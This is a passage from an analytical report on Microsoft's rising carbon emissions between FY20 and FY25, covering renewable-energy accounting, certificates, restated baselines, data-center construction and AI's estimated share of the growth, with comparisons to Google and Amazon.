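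The 14 million tons still have a real basis. Microsoft deserves credit for the coal and gas that its wind and solar contracts displaced, provided that developers would not have built the same plants without them. It says that over 90% of the renewable energy it counted toward its 2025 target came from long-term contracts, generally for new projects that needed its money. The rest was renewable power in its ordinary utility supply, including power that state laws required utilities to provide, so Microsoft can hardly claim to have caused much of it.

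Some of the benefit also predates the pledge. Microsoft's location-based Scope 2 emissions were already 3.9 million tons higher than its market-based ones in FY20. The gap has grown by about 5.4 million tons since then, and this increase is a better measure of how much further its electricity purchases have reduced its emissions on paper.

The chart is less useful as an answer to the workers because both lines assume the same growth. The dotted line represents Microsoft building the same data centers without buying the clean power, but the workers object to how much the company built and how fast. To answer them, Microsoft would have to compare its record with a slower expansion, or show that it could not have bought more clean power and low-carbon materials for the expansion it chose.

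### Emissions per dollar of revenue

Microsoft's emissions look better relative to its revenue. It emitted 91.3 tons of carbon dioxide for every million dollars of revenue in FY20 and 68.1 tons in FY24. The figure rose to 75.0 tons in FY25, still 18% below FY20.

Measuring emissions against revenue makes some allowance for Microsoft's growth. Its annual revenue nearly doubled over those five years, from $143 billion to $282 billion. If it had still emitted 91.3 tons per million dollars of revenue, its FY25 emissions would have been almost 26 million tons. They were actually about 21 million tons under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, slightly more than the headline total.

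Microsoft's decision to stop buying unbundled certificates partly explains the FY25 rise in its emissions per million dollars of revenue. Scope 2 went from nearly 2% of the company's emissions to 13% in a single year. If Scope 2 had stayed at its FY24 level, Microsoft would have emitted about 66 or 67 tons per million dollars, slightly less than the year before. But this also means the low FY24 figure depended partly on certificates that Smith and Nakagawa themselves now describe as "non-additional".

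Inflation is a bigger problem for this measure. When a company raises its prices, its emissions per dollar fall even if nothing else changes. US consumer prices rose by about 23% between FY20 and FY25. In FY20 dollars, Microsoft's FY25 figure would be about 92 or 93 tons per million, slightly above its FY20 level. Consumer prices are only a rough guide to software and cloud computing prices, and a different index would give a different result. Still, an 18% improvement over five years of high inflation is weak evidence that the business has become cleaner.

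Microsoft's pledge is also set in tons of emissions, regardless of revenue. Meeting the 2030 targets at FY25 sales would mean emitting about 22 tons per million dollars of revenue, less than a third of the current figure. If sales doubled again, that figure would have to fall to about 11 tons.

### Building markets for clean materials and power

Microsoft also argues that its annual total misses some of the good the company does as an early customer for clean technology. In the July report, it lists market building as one of four ways it is working toward its goals, along with efficiency, policy and partnerships.

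For example, a company that wants to make steel with hydrogen instead of coal faces higher costs than its rivals and has no track record to show a bank. A large customer that agrees to pay extra for the steel for ten years can help the company borrow, much as a power purchase agreement helps a wind developer. If the plant works, the next one should be cheaper and easier to finance, and eventually other customers can buy clean steel without paying much extra. Microsoft says it uses long contracts in the same way to help carbon removal companies raise money.

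Renewable power shows that early buyers can help a market grow, and Microsoft has signed long-term contracts for it since 2013. But wind and solar power also benefited from decades of government support and large falls in manufacturing costs, so corporate purchases explain only part of that growth.

The money Microsoft has put into its Climate Innovation Fund is modest by its own standards. It has allocated $815 million to 67 recipients, which work on areas such as lower-carbon materials, cleaner aviation fuel and carbon-free electricity. The company says they have since attracted billions of dollars from other investors. But Microsoft announced in 2020 that it would spend $1 billion over four years, and more than two years after that period ended, almost a fifth of the money was still unallocated. The amount allocated since 2020 equals about 0.3% of Microsoft's revenue in FY25 alone.

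These figures are counts of dollars and companies, so they can't offset tons of emissions. How much a fund like this has achieved is also hard to measure, because some of the recipients would have found other investors. The argument fits the long-term problem of climate change better than it fits a promise with a 2030 deadline. A steel plant can take years to finance and build, and most of its lifetime output may go to other customers and lower their emissions. That could help the climate more than a small cut in Microsoft's own total, but it wouldn't count toward the pledge.

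### AI as a tool for climate work

Smith and Nakagawa believe AI can bring "broad societal, economic, and environmental benefits". Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, for example, works with researchers, nonprofits and governments on water supplies, conservation and climate projects. If AI makes it much easier to run a power grid or design a better battery, the emissions from training and running it could be small compared with the benefits.

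The Grantham Research Institute estimates that AI could cut the world's emissions by up to 5.4 billion tons a year, more than 260 times Microsoft's headline total. If Microsoft's products accounted for 1% of that maximum, they would avoid 54 million tons a year.

But the Alpines' modeling suggests the opposite, and Microsoft also sells to oil companies. If Microsoft wants credit for the emissions its customers avoid, it should also count the emissions it helps oil companies cause.

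Some smaller savings are easier to believe but still go mostly uncounted. Microsoft has added energy-saving features to Windows, and it offers programmers guidance on writing software that uses less power on GitHub, its site for sharing and developing code. Microsoft doesn't count the electricity that other manufacturers' computers use to run Windows, so most of the benefit from the Windows features doesn't show up in its reported emissions.

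Using AI for climate work doesn't require Microsoft to build data centers at its current pace. A grid operator or a battery laboratory needs a small share of the computing that Microsoft sells. The company doesn't publish how much of its AI capacity goes to climate work, so outsiders can't weigh the climate benefits of AI against the emissions from the whole expansion.

### The Community-First plan

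Microsoft announced a plan called Community-First AI Infrastructure in January 2026. It was responding to growing opposition from people with higher electricity bills and dwindling water supplies, the technology news site GeekWire reported. The company promised to:

- Pay the full cost of the power its data centers use.
- Stop seeking local property tax breaks.
- Replenish more water than it uses.
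- Train local workers.
- Invest in AI education and community programs.

Local opposition stopped or delayed at least 75 data center projects, together worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures summarized by 新浪网.

None of the promises on that list limits carbon emissions. If Microsoft pays the full cost of its power, that should protect local households from higher bills, but a data center that runs on a new gas plant would satisfy the promise just as well as one that runs on a wind farm. Stand.earth made a similar complaint in its response, whose title said the plan failed to mention renewables.

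The water promise could make the climate goals slightly harder to meet. Stand.earth points out that data centers that use less water often rely on refrigerants instead, some of which act as powerful greenhouse gases if they leak. Microsoft would have to report such leaks under Scope 1, but they would probably add little to its total emissions. Stand.earth is also skeptical about jobs, saying that a finished data center rarely needs more than 100 or 200 people on site and that the workforce at many projects falls by 95% once construction ends.

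Brad Smith introduced the plan as one for communities across the United States. Microsoft's launch text, quoted in Windows Central's skeptical commentary *Microsoft claims "Community First" AI data center infrastructure*, applies it to places where "we build, own, and operate our datacenters". Read literally, these descriptions leave out data centers in other countries and the rented sites that concern Stand.earth.

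The plan gives residents several things they have asked for, and towns worried about their water supply or electricity bills have good reason to want them. But Smith and Nakagawa also presented it in July as part of how Microsoft combines growth with sustainability. That argument works better for water than for carbon. Water returned to a river helps the people who live along it, so it makes sense for Microsoft to focus on the places where it operates. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a power plant emits it, and addressing one town's concerns about water or bills does not reduce those emissions.

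Microsoft has also started to publish the energy and water use of its data centers by metropolitan area. These figures are less detailed than the site-by-site figures that the customers organized by ClimateAction.Tech requested in November, because one metropolitan area can contain several data centers, but they let outsiders estimate location-based emissions for each area.

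## How much emissions rose and how much of the rise comes from AI

Microsoft's headline emissions total rose 57.5% between FY20 and FY25. More than half of that increase came in FY25, when the total grew 25.1%. The table shows the main figures from Microsoft's July 2026 fact sheet.

| Fiscal year | Headline total (million tons) | Scope 1 and 2, market-based (million tons) | Capital goods (million tons) | Electricity use (TWh) |
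|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY20 | 12.88 | 0.57 | 3.43 | 10.8 |
| FY21 | 13.77 | 0.55 | 4.09 | 13.6 |
| FY22 | 13.64 | 0.43 | 4.79 | 18.2 |
| FY23 | 16.11 | 0.54 | 5.99 | 23.6 |
| FY24 | 16.22 | 0.40 | 6.29 | 29.8 |
| FY25 | 20.29 | 2.88 | 9.04 | 37.0 |

Capital goods are the long-lasting things a company buys, which for Microsoft means buildings, servers and other equipment. Emissions from making them grew by 5.6 million tons over the five years, while the company's headline emissions total grew by 7.4 million tons.

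Electricity use more than tripled over the same period, but Scope 1 and 2 emissions stayed near half a million tons until FY25 because Microsoft bought enough renewable power and certificates to cover nearly all of its electricity use. Total emissions dipped slightly in FY22, partly because Microsoft's accounting that year credited renewable power to its customers' Xbox and Surface devices, which took 0.87 million tons off the total. Without the credit, emissions would have risen to about 14.5 million tons.

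### Two totals and a restated baseline

The fact sheet also gives a FY25 total of 21.12 million tons, up 26.5% in a year and 62% since FY20. Unlike the headline total, this one follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol throughout, and it is 0.83 million tons higher. The different treatment of devices' electricity, including the renewable power Microsoft credits to them, accounts for 0.71 million tons of the gap, and certificates for cleaner aviation and marine fuel account for the other 0.12 million.

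ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* mixes headline and protocol figures. It puts Scope 3 at 85.8% of Microsoft's footprint, which is its share of the headline total, but its growth at around 12%, which is the protocol figure. In the headline total, Scope 3 grew by 10%.

The starting point has also moved. A year earlier, Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) gave a headline total of 12.04 million tons for FY20 and 14.86 million for FY24. The company has since raised them to 12.88 million and 16.22 million, for several reasons:

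- It added the purchases of Activision Blizzard King, the video game company it acquired in October 2023.
- It used newer emissions data from its suppliers.
- It applied a more detailed freight calculator to every year.
- It changed its assumptions about how its devices travel from warehouses to shops and customers.
- It used Europe's "residual" grid averages in more categories.

Companies restate old figures so that a change in method doesn't look like a change in emissions. Comparing the new FY25 total with the old FY24 one would show a rise of 37% instead of 25%. The restatement made Microsoft's record look worse, raising the reported increase in emissions between FY20 and FY24 from 23.4% to 25.9%. It also loosened the 2030 target slightly. The ceiling for Scope 3 emissions is half the baseline, so the larger baseline raised it from about 5.7 million tons to 6.15 million.

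APEX checked the original FY20 figures and Deloitte reviewed those for each later year, including FY25, but neither firm has reviewed the restated figures. Both growth rates therefore compare a figure reviewed by an outside firm with one that Microsoft has since changed on its own. Deloitte's FY25 review was also fairly light. Deloitte asked questions, ran analytical checks and, for a selection of figures, tested the arithmetic, compared the numbers with company records or watched how staff collected the data. It warned that a different but equally acceptable method could have produced materially different amounts.

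### What changed in FY25

The headline total rose by 4.08 million tons in FY25. That figure is the net result of several larger changes, some of them downward.

| Source of emissions | Change from FY24 to FY25 (million tons) |
|---|---|
| Capital goods | +2.75 |
| Scope 2, market-based | +2.45 |
| Producing fuel for power plants, and losses on power lines | +0.37 |
| Everything else | +0.12 |
| Purchased goods and services | −0.48 |
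| Use of sold products | −1.14 |
| Headline total | +4.08 |

(The rows add up to 4.07 because of rounding.)

Capital goods and electricity together added 5.2 million tons, more than the whole net increase. In its sustainability report, Microsoft likewise attributes the rise mainly to new data centers and to its decision to stop using unbundled certificates.

Microsoft's decision to drop the certificates explains why its Scope 2 emissions grew to more than ten times their previous level while its electricity use grew by 24%. The decision did not cause any power plant to emit more, so a large part of the reported increase comes from stricter counting.

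Another accounting change worked in Microsoft's favor. In FY25, the company resumed crediting renewable power to customers' devices, which it had not done in FY23 or FY24. The credit cut the devices' reported emissions from 1.85 million tons to 0.83 million, lowering the headline total by 1.02 million tons. Actual use of the devices accounts for only about 0.12 million tons of the 1.14 million ton decline in their reported emissions.

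Anyone who removes the effect of the certificates should also remove the effect of the device credit. The next table shows how much difference these choices make.

| Way of counting | FY24 (million tons) | FY25 (million tons) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Microsoft reports it | 16.22 | 20.29 | 25% |
| Scope 2 held at its FY24 level | 16.22 | 17.84 | 10% |
| Scope 2 held at its FY24 level, no device credit | 16.22 | 18.86 | 16% |
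| Location-based Scope 2 | 25.91 | 29.61 | 14% |
| Location-based Scope 2, no device credit | 25.91 | 30.63 | 18% |

The 10% figure assumes that Microsoft would have bought enough extra certificates to keep its Scope 2 emissions at 0.26 million tons while using 7.2 TWh more electricity. It also uses the reported emissions from producing power plants' fuel, although ending the certificate purchases probably raised those too. So the rise with the certificates might have been slightly under 10%.

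The location-based figures exclude the effect of certificates. Using them means assuming that grid averages are a fair measure of the emissions Microsoft's electricity causes, whatever clean power it has paid for. Only Scope 2 changes, because Microsoft doesn't publish a location-based figure for fuel production and line losses.

The 25% figure overstates how much Microsoft's emissions rose in a single year. Growth of 16% to 18% is a better estimate because it treats both accounting changes alike. Over the whole period, however, the headline figures understate the increase. With location-based accounting for electricity, Microsoft's total rose 77% between FY20 and FY25, compared with 57.5% in the headline figures. The purchases that kept the earlier totals low also hid much of the growth in its use of grid electricity.

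### The carbon in servers and buildings

Capital goods made up 27% of the headline total in FY20 and 45% in FY25. Microsoft doesn't say how much of that comes from servers and how much from buildings, but both are carbon-intensive to make.

Cement kilns emit carbon dioxide both from the fuel they burn and from the limestone they heat. Chip factories put each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps, and many of these factories are in Asia. Google attributes part of its rising emissions to suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region whose grids still rely heavily on fossil fuels, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*.

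Microsoft can choose cleaner suppliers or pay more for low-carbon materials, but the supply is limited. Amazon used lower-carbon steel, concrete, aluminum or timber in 61 building projects in 2025, including data centers and warehouses, and estimates that this avoided 195,000 tons of emissions. It emitted 80.85 million tons in total that year.

The boom looks especially sharp because Microsoft counts all these emissions in the year of purchase. If it spread the emissions from each year's purchases evenly over six years, FY25 would show about 5.6 million tons, the average for FY20 to FY25, instead of 9.04 million. The total over time would be the same, but annual emissions would rise more gradually and keep rising for a while after construction slowed.

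Capital goods emissions rose by only 0.3 million tons in FY24, then by 2.75 million in FY25. The average, about 1.5 million tons a year, is a better guide to the pace of growth than either year's figure.

Microsoft says it used supplier data to calculate 78% of its capital goods emissions. The 78% includes estimates based on suppliers' emissions per dollar of revenue, averaged over all their customers, rather than on measurements of the goods Microsoft bought.

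Prices can distort these estimates. If a manufacturer emits 200 tons per million dollars of revenue and Microsoft buys $10 million of cooling equipment from it, Microsoft would report 2,000 tons. If a shortage raised the price of the same equipment to $15 million the next year, Microsoft would report 3,000 tons, even though the factory had emitted no more. The error would shrink once the manufacturer reported new figures, because its higher revenue would lower its emissions per dollar. A jump in chip prices should affect Microsoft's server figures less, because they don't rely on spending in the same way.

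Microsoft's restatement gives some idea of how far off the estimates could be. The company raised its capital goods figure by 11% for FY20 and by 4% for FY24. The category grew by 44% in FY25 and by 163% over five years, so errors of the size Microsoft has found so far could not account for that growth.

### Why nobody can read AI's share from Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft doesn't report emissions from AI separately. Its 2025 sustainability report, as Windows Central quoted it, attributed the rise in emissions up to FY24 to "growth-related factors such as AI and cloud expansion", but gave no separate figure for each.

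The pledge covers all of Microsoft's emissions, so AI's share of the growth doesn't affect whether the company meets it. That share does matter to the workers' accusation, which is specifically about AI. If most of the growth came from ordinary cloud computing, Microsoft would still be missing its goals, but AI would be a smaller part of the reason.

The two kinds of growth may also affect the climate differently. When a business moves its payroll from its own machines to Azure, Microsoft's emissions go up and the customer's go down. Amazon cites research estimating that its data centers do the same work 4.1 times more efficiently than customers' own, so such a move could lower the world's emissions. But much of the work that AI models do doesn't replace anything customers were running on their own machines.

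Multiplying the number of queries by the energy each one uses doesn't give a reliable estimate of AI's emissions, because the energy per query changes too quickly and varies too much. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Meanwhile, people have started using AI to make videos and carry out long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. The University of Michigan (2026) notes that training a model once can use as much energy as hundreds of millions of answers, but that answering can use more in total if enough people use the model. Microsoft hasn't published its mix of these tasks.

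### What researchers estimate for the industry

Researchers have therefore tried to measure AI through the equipment and buildings it uses. For *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), Xie, Bistline and colleagues built a worldwide inventory of 9,946 data centers from company websites, government records, utility documents and other public sources. They found firm public evidence of AI use at 181 sites. They then trained a statistical model on the features of such sites, including power capacity, cooling and power draw per server rack, and used it to look for similar ones. They counted borderline sites only in part.

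Each site's electricity use was estimated from its power capacity, how heavily its servers run and how much extra power its cooling takes. Multiplying that by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity, with adjustments for sites that generate their own power, gave the site's emissions. By this method, AI-oriented data centers used 57.2 TWh in 2024 and emitted 20.4 million tons, 70% of it in the United States.

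Xie and colleagues give a range of 19.3 to 21.0 million tons, but the real uncertainty is wider. The range reflects unknowns such as how fully a data center runs, but not possible mistakes in deciding which sites are AI sites, and they treat the grid figures as exact. Their method counts all the electricity used by sites that do both AI and ordinary computing, which makes the estimate too high. It also misses AI that runs in data centers with no visible sign of it, which makes the estimate too low. It isn't clear which error is larger.

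*The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) gave an earlier, higher estimate that AI systems could have emitted between 32.6 and 79.7 million tons in 2025. Because operators don't report AI separately, Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, estimated these emissions from the power demand of AI systems and data centers' general performance figures.

The two results cover different years and are closer than they look. The IEA found that electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. If emissions grew at the same rate from 20.4 million tons in 2024, they would have reached about 31 million in 2025, just below the bottom of de Vries-Gao's range. The top of that range is more than twice as high, so even the global figure is very uncertain.

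The world's data centers emitted about 189 million metric tons from their electricity use in 2025, according to a United Nations University report described in PBS's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (2026). De Vries-Gao's range is 17% to 42% of that total, but the comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods.

Estimates of grid emissions also differ. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates that the largest American data centers emit about 45 million tons a year for all kinds of computing, or 0.545 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Microsoft's location-based figure for North America works out to 0.30 kilograms. Xie and colleagues report regional averages within the United States of 0.11 to 0.514, so an average of 0.545 for sites across the country seems high. But the estimates depend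 a good deal on which power plants a researcher assigns to a data center.

### AI's share of the growth

AI's share of the increase is larger than its share of the total, because AI is growing faster than other computing. VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025) estimates that AI accounted for 15% to 20% of data centers' electricity use in 2024. The IEA says their total use rose 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh.

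If data centers used 100 units of electricity in 2024 and 15 of them went to AI, 50% growth in AI's use would add 7.5 units, or about 44% of the 17-unit growth in total use. If AI started with 20 units, its share of the growth would be about 59%. Starting from the 57.2 TWh that Xie and colleagues found, it would be 41%. These estimates combine sources that define AI use differently, but they all suggest that AI caused around half of the recent growth in data centers' electricity use.

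AI's share at Microsoft is probably higher than the industry average, because Microsoft sells AI computing to other companies and has added AI to many of its own products. AI probably accounts for more of the growth in its capital goods than in its electricity. Expanding into AI requires new machines and often new buildings, while a company that already has enough ordinary servers needs to buy only replacements.

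Microsoft's electricity use was already growing quickly before the AI boom, which is a reason not to attribute too much of the rise in emissions to AI. Demand for AI took off after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the end of FY22. Microsoft's electricity use grew by about 30% a year between FY20 and FY22 and about 27% a year between FY22 and FY25, so the percentage growth rate did not increase with the AI boom.

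Microsoft's electricity use grew by 3.7 TWh a year before the AI boom and by 6.3 TWh a year after it began. If use had kept rising by 3.7 TWh a year, it would have reached about 29 TWh in FY25 instead of 37 TWh, so the boom would account for about 30% of the growth since FY20. But if we assume that use would have kept growing by the same percentage each year without the boom, the boom accounts for none of that growth.

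By the same test, AI plays a larger role in construction emissions. Emissions from capital goods grew by about 18% a year before FY22 and 24% a year afterward. The AI boom explains 21% to 40% of their growth since FY20, depending on which of the two trends would have continued without it.

These calculations probably understate AI's effect. The early years include the pandemic, when people moved work, study and play online, so ordinary cloud growth would probably have slowed afterward. The test also counts any AI that Microsoft ran before ChatGPT as ordinary computing.

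The evidence suggests that AI caused about half or more of Microsoft's growth in data center construction and electricity use in FY25, but a smaller share of the growth since FY20. The workers are right that AI has become a main cause of rising emissions. But AI does not account for the whole 57.5% rise, because Microsoft's cloud business was expanding quickly before the AI boom began. To settle the matter, the company would have to publish separate figures for its AI servers' electricity use and purchases.

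The industry estimates can't fill that gap for construction because Xie and colleagues leave out the emissions from making servers and buildings. Those emissions were more than three times as large as Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions in FY25.

### Google and Amazon

Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing report similar increases.

| Company | Latest reported year | Rise in that year | Rise since baseline |
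|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | 25% | 57.5% since FY20 |
| Google | 2025 | 18% | 81% since 2019 |
| Amazon | 2025 | 16% | 58% since 2019 |

Google's rise was the largest annual increase it has ever reported. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company attributed it largely to the manufacture of AI hardware, including chips and servers. Google's electricity use grew by 37% in 2025, faster than Microsoft's in FY25. ESG Dive reports the 81% increase since 2019 and says Google acknowledged that its climate impact has grown alongside AI. Google is the smallest emitter of the three. Its *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* says that nine Google products helped others avoid 41 million tons in 2025, roughly three times the company's own emissions, which implies a total of about 14 million tons.

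Amazon is harder to compare with Microsoft because it also delivers packages. Its emissions rose from 69.55 million tons to 80.85 million. Supply chain emissions grew by 20% and make up 76% of the total, so they account for roughly 10 million of the 11.3 million tons added. They include emissions from building data centers, but also from building warehouses, making Amazon's own products and the fuel that outside delivery firms burn. Emissions from purchased electricity grew by 34% but are only 5% of the total. Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (2026) reports that emissions have risen 58% since 2019 and lists both data center construction and deliveries among the causes.

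Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, was more direct, telling Semafor that Amazon's carbon footprint was rising because of its data centers and would keep rising for years (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*).

Microsoft's 25% increase is the largest of the three, and much of the gap comes from its decision to stop using certificates. Without that change and the device credit, its increase would have been about 16%, close to those of both rivals. Microsoft therefore doesn't seem to have handled the boom much worse than they did. But all three companies saw similar increases while building data centers at the same time, so it is hard to attribute Microsoft's rise to bad luck with a few suppliers.

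The comparison may make Microsoft look better than it should, because its latest figures end in June 2025, six months before Google's and Amazon's, and data center construction was speeding up. The IEA used satellite tracking to find that the capacity of "AI factories", the most advanced data centers built specifically for AI, more than tripled in the 18 months before its report. It also expected the largest technology companies to raise their capital spending by another 75% in 2026.

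Microsoft published its FY25 figures just over a year after the fiscal year ended. On the same schedule, its figures for July 2025 to June 2026 would appear in the summer of 2027.

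## Whether Microsoft's electricity is as clean as it says

Microsoft says it matched 100% of the electricity it used in FY25 with renewable energy. In the same year, its market-based Scope 2 emissions rose more than tenfold, from 0.26 million tons to 2.71 million, even though matched electricity counts as zero emissions under that method. Both figures can be right because Microsoft calculates the percentage globally and the emissions market by market.

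### How a company can match 100% and still report emissions

Microsoft used 37.0 TWh (million megawatt-hours) of electricity in FY25 and matched 34.5 TWh of it, or 93%, with long-term contracts and on-site generation. To reach 100%, it also counts some of the renewable power that was already on the grids its sites use, about 2.5 TWh by subtraction. It counts this power only where a utility or government retires the certificates on behalf of all customers, or where nobody can claim the power for a particular customer. Counting it doesn't break the 2020 promise, which was to sign contracts for all of the company's "carbon-emitting electricity".

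Microsoft counts the renewable share of grid power toward its 100% renewable total, but this doesn't bring its reported emissions to zero. Suppose an office uses 100 MWh from a grid that is 30% renewable and emits an average of 0.4 tons per MWh. Microsoft can add 30 MWh to its renewable total, but it calculates Scope 2 emissions by multiplying all 100 MWh by 0.4, and reports 40 tons.

A company can match 100% of its electricity use with renewable power and still have to report emissions, partly because of where it buys that power. For example, a company might use 60 MWh in the United States and 40 in Asia, and buy 80 MWh of wind power in the United States and 20 in Asia. Its purchases equal its total use, but under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the extra American wind power can't cover Asian electricity, so the company still has to report emissions from 20 MWh in Asia.

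Microsoft's regional figures for FY25 show a similar pattern.

| Region | Electricity (TWh) | Location-based Scope 2 (million tons) | Market-based Scope 2 (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.9 | 6.27 | 0.001 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 | 2.54 | 0.62 |
| Asia | 5.5 | 3.14 | 2.05 |
| Latin America | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Asia used 15% of the electricity and accounts for 76% of the market-based emissions. In North America, Microsoft reports just 1,232 tons.

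Microsoft almost certainly bought more renewable power than it used in some markets and counted the excess toward its 100%, making up for shortfalls in others. This has to be inferred, because Microsoft doesn't publish its purchases by region. If the 2.5 TWh without contracts had caused all 2.71 million tons, that electricity would have emitted 1.09 tons per MWh, about as much as a coal plant and nearly twice the average for the Asian grids Microsoft uses (0.57). At the Asian average, Microsoft had about 3.6 TWh without contracts in Asia alone.

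Much of the uncovered electricity probably goes to buildings that Microsoft rents. The data centers it owns and lists in Asia and the Pacific used only 0.7 TWh, or 13% of its total for the region, compared with 56% in North America. Offices and labs use some of the rest, but probably not most of it. Stand.earth's demand that Microsoft hold rented data centers to the same standard as its own therefore matters most in Asia.

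Clean power is also harder to buy in Asia. The International Telecommunication Union found that digital companies in East Asia and the Pacific got 18.5% of their electricity from renewables, compared with 68% in North America, according to Eco-Business' *Chinese and US tech firms drive bulk of digital power use*. Nakagawa and Walsh describe a 20-year agreement in Japan as one of the first of its kind in that market. The project has a capacity of 25 megawatts, so even if it ran at full power all year, it would match only 4% of Microsoft's electricity use in Asia. Microsoft didn't create these conditions, but it quadrupled its electricity use in the region under them between FY20 and FY25.

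### The certificates Microsoft gave up

Microsoft used to fill such gaps with unbundled certificates bought on short-term deals. Counting those certificates, it had already matched 100% of its electricity in FY22, FY23 and FY24. Its stricter published figure for "direct" renewable electricity, which excludes them, reached 100% in FY25.

| Fiscal year | Direct renewable electricity | Minimum share covered by short-term certificates | Market-based Scope 2 (million tons) |
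|---|---|---|---|
| FY22 | 62% | 38% | 0.29 |
| FY23 | 59% | 41% | 0.39 |
| FY24 | 78% | 22% | 0.26 |
| FY25 | 100% | None counted | 2.71 |

The minimum shares are inferred from the gap between the two measures. The true shares were probably higher, because the direct figure includes renewable power from the grid, which the older measure left out.

Microsoft made real progress in FY25 by the stricter measure. Long-term contracts and on-site generation covered at most 23.3 TWh in FY24 and 34.5 TWh in FY25. That increase of at least 11 TWh exceeded the 7.2 TWh growth in Microsoft's electricity use.

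When Microsoft gave up the certificates in February 2025, Nakagawa said in the company's *Progress on the road to 2030* (2025) that it would spend the money from its internal carbon fee on more effective, longer-term investments, including clean power contracts and carbon removal. Trellis' *Microsoft pivots as AI makes emissions cuts harder* (2025) presented the decision as an attempt to balance rising emissions from AI.

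Microsoft also no longer buys carbon removal credits from existing projects each year to make itself carbon neutral, and it no longer reports whether it is. Its earlier claim of carbon neutrality covered Scope 1, market-based Scope 2 and business flights. Nakagawa warned that the change "may take us out of carbon-neutral position". Microsoft has almost certainly lost that position, since its Scope 1 and 2 emissions were 2.88 million tons in FY25.

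The change may not be permanent. In its 2026 sustainability report, Microsoft refers to "pausing" its use of the certificates on one page and "stopping" it on another, while the fact sheet says it has discontinued the program. If this is a pause, Microsoft could buy certificates again in 2030 and lower its reported Scope 2 emissions without adding clean power to the grid.

Under the new rule, a five-year deal for certificates from an old dam could still count as direct renewable electricity, because Microsoft treats a purchase of unbundled certificates as short-term only if the seller delivers all of them within two years of signing. Microsoft says its long-term contracts are generally for new projects, so such deals may be rare, but it doesn't publish how many of these deals it has.

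Microsoft's defenders can fairly call its FY25 accounts more honest than the earlier ones, but its critics have grounds to say that the earlier ones hid emissions. Microsoft's own figures give an idea of how much. Nakagawa and Walsh estimate that the company's renewable purchases, excluding short-term certificates, lowered its reported Scope 2 emissions by 25 million tons between FY20 and FY25. The gap between location-based and market-based emissions in the fact sheet totals 41 million tons over those six years, so the other 16 million tons seem to have come from short-term certificates.

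Without those certificates, Microsoft would have reported about 18 million tons of Scope 2 emissions for FY20 through FY24, instead of 1.8 million. That is an average of 3.6 million tons a year, more than the 2.71 million it reported for FY25. The estimate is rough because it relies on a rounded figure, 25 million, that Microsoft published several months before the final FY25 data. But it suggests that the tenfold jump is misleading about the trend. If every year is counted the same way, Microsoft's market-based emissions in FY25 were probably below their average for the previous five years.

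### What the grid supplied

The location-based method excludes all these purchases. By this measure, Microsoft's electricity emissions reached 12.03 million tons in FY25, 2.8 times their FY20 level. Electricity use rose more, to 3.4 times its FY20 level.

Emissions grew more slowly because average emissions per megawatt-hour fell about 19%, from 0.40 tons to 0.32. The average fell in every region, and by 37% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. At the FY20 rate, Microsoft's electricity would have emitted about 14.9 million tons in FY25, so cleaner grids prevented nearly 3 million tons of emissions. Microsoft's wind and solar contracts contributed some of that improvement, as did other buyers, governments and utilities.

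The 12.03 million tons may be slightly too high, because Microsoft has to use older grid data. Its American averages are for 2023, and those for much of the rest of the world are for 2022. If the grids have become cleaner since then, the real figure is lower.

The two methods differ most in North America. Based on grid averages, power plants there emitted 6.27 million tons to supply Microsoft's sites, about 5,000 times what the company reports under the market-based method. Its claim of 100% renewable energy therefore describes the energy it purchases rather than the power its data centers use.

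### Whether the purchases built anything new

Microsoft's electricity purchases help the climate only if they lead to clean power that wouldn't otherwise exist. This condition, called additionality, is hard to prove because nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the contract.

Microsoft says its long-term contracts generally went to new projects that needed its money, but this is the company's own judgment. Deloitte reviewed the 100% figure against criteria that concern the type of contract and who holds the certificates. Those criteria don't require a project to be new or to have needed Microsoft's money.

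There is a good case that many of the contracts did matter, because they help developers borrow the money to build.

But a developer who signs with Microsoft might otherwise have found another customer. Nakagawa and Walsh cite figures from Bloomberg New Energy Finance showing that more than 200 companies have together bought nearly 200 gigawatts of clean power since 2008. When many companies compete for the same projects, a project that loses one buyer may still go ahead. Grid connections can also limit how much gets built. If a grid operator can connect only ten solar farms in a year and developers want to build twenty, Microsoft's contract may affect which ten get built without increasing the total. Microsoft complains that grids can't connect new plants fast enough. Its long-term contracts are much more likely to be additional than the old certificates were, but probably not all of them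 are.

Microsoft had contracted 40 gigawatts of renewable capacity by February 2026, up from 34 a year earlier. By July, the company was describing the total as "up to" 40 gigawatts. The total includes a framework agreement with the developer Brookfield for up to 10.5 gigawatts, so about a quarter of the portfolio depends on how much Brookfield delivers.

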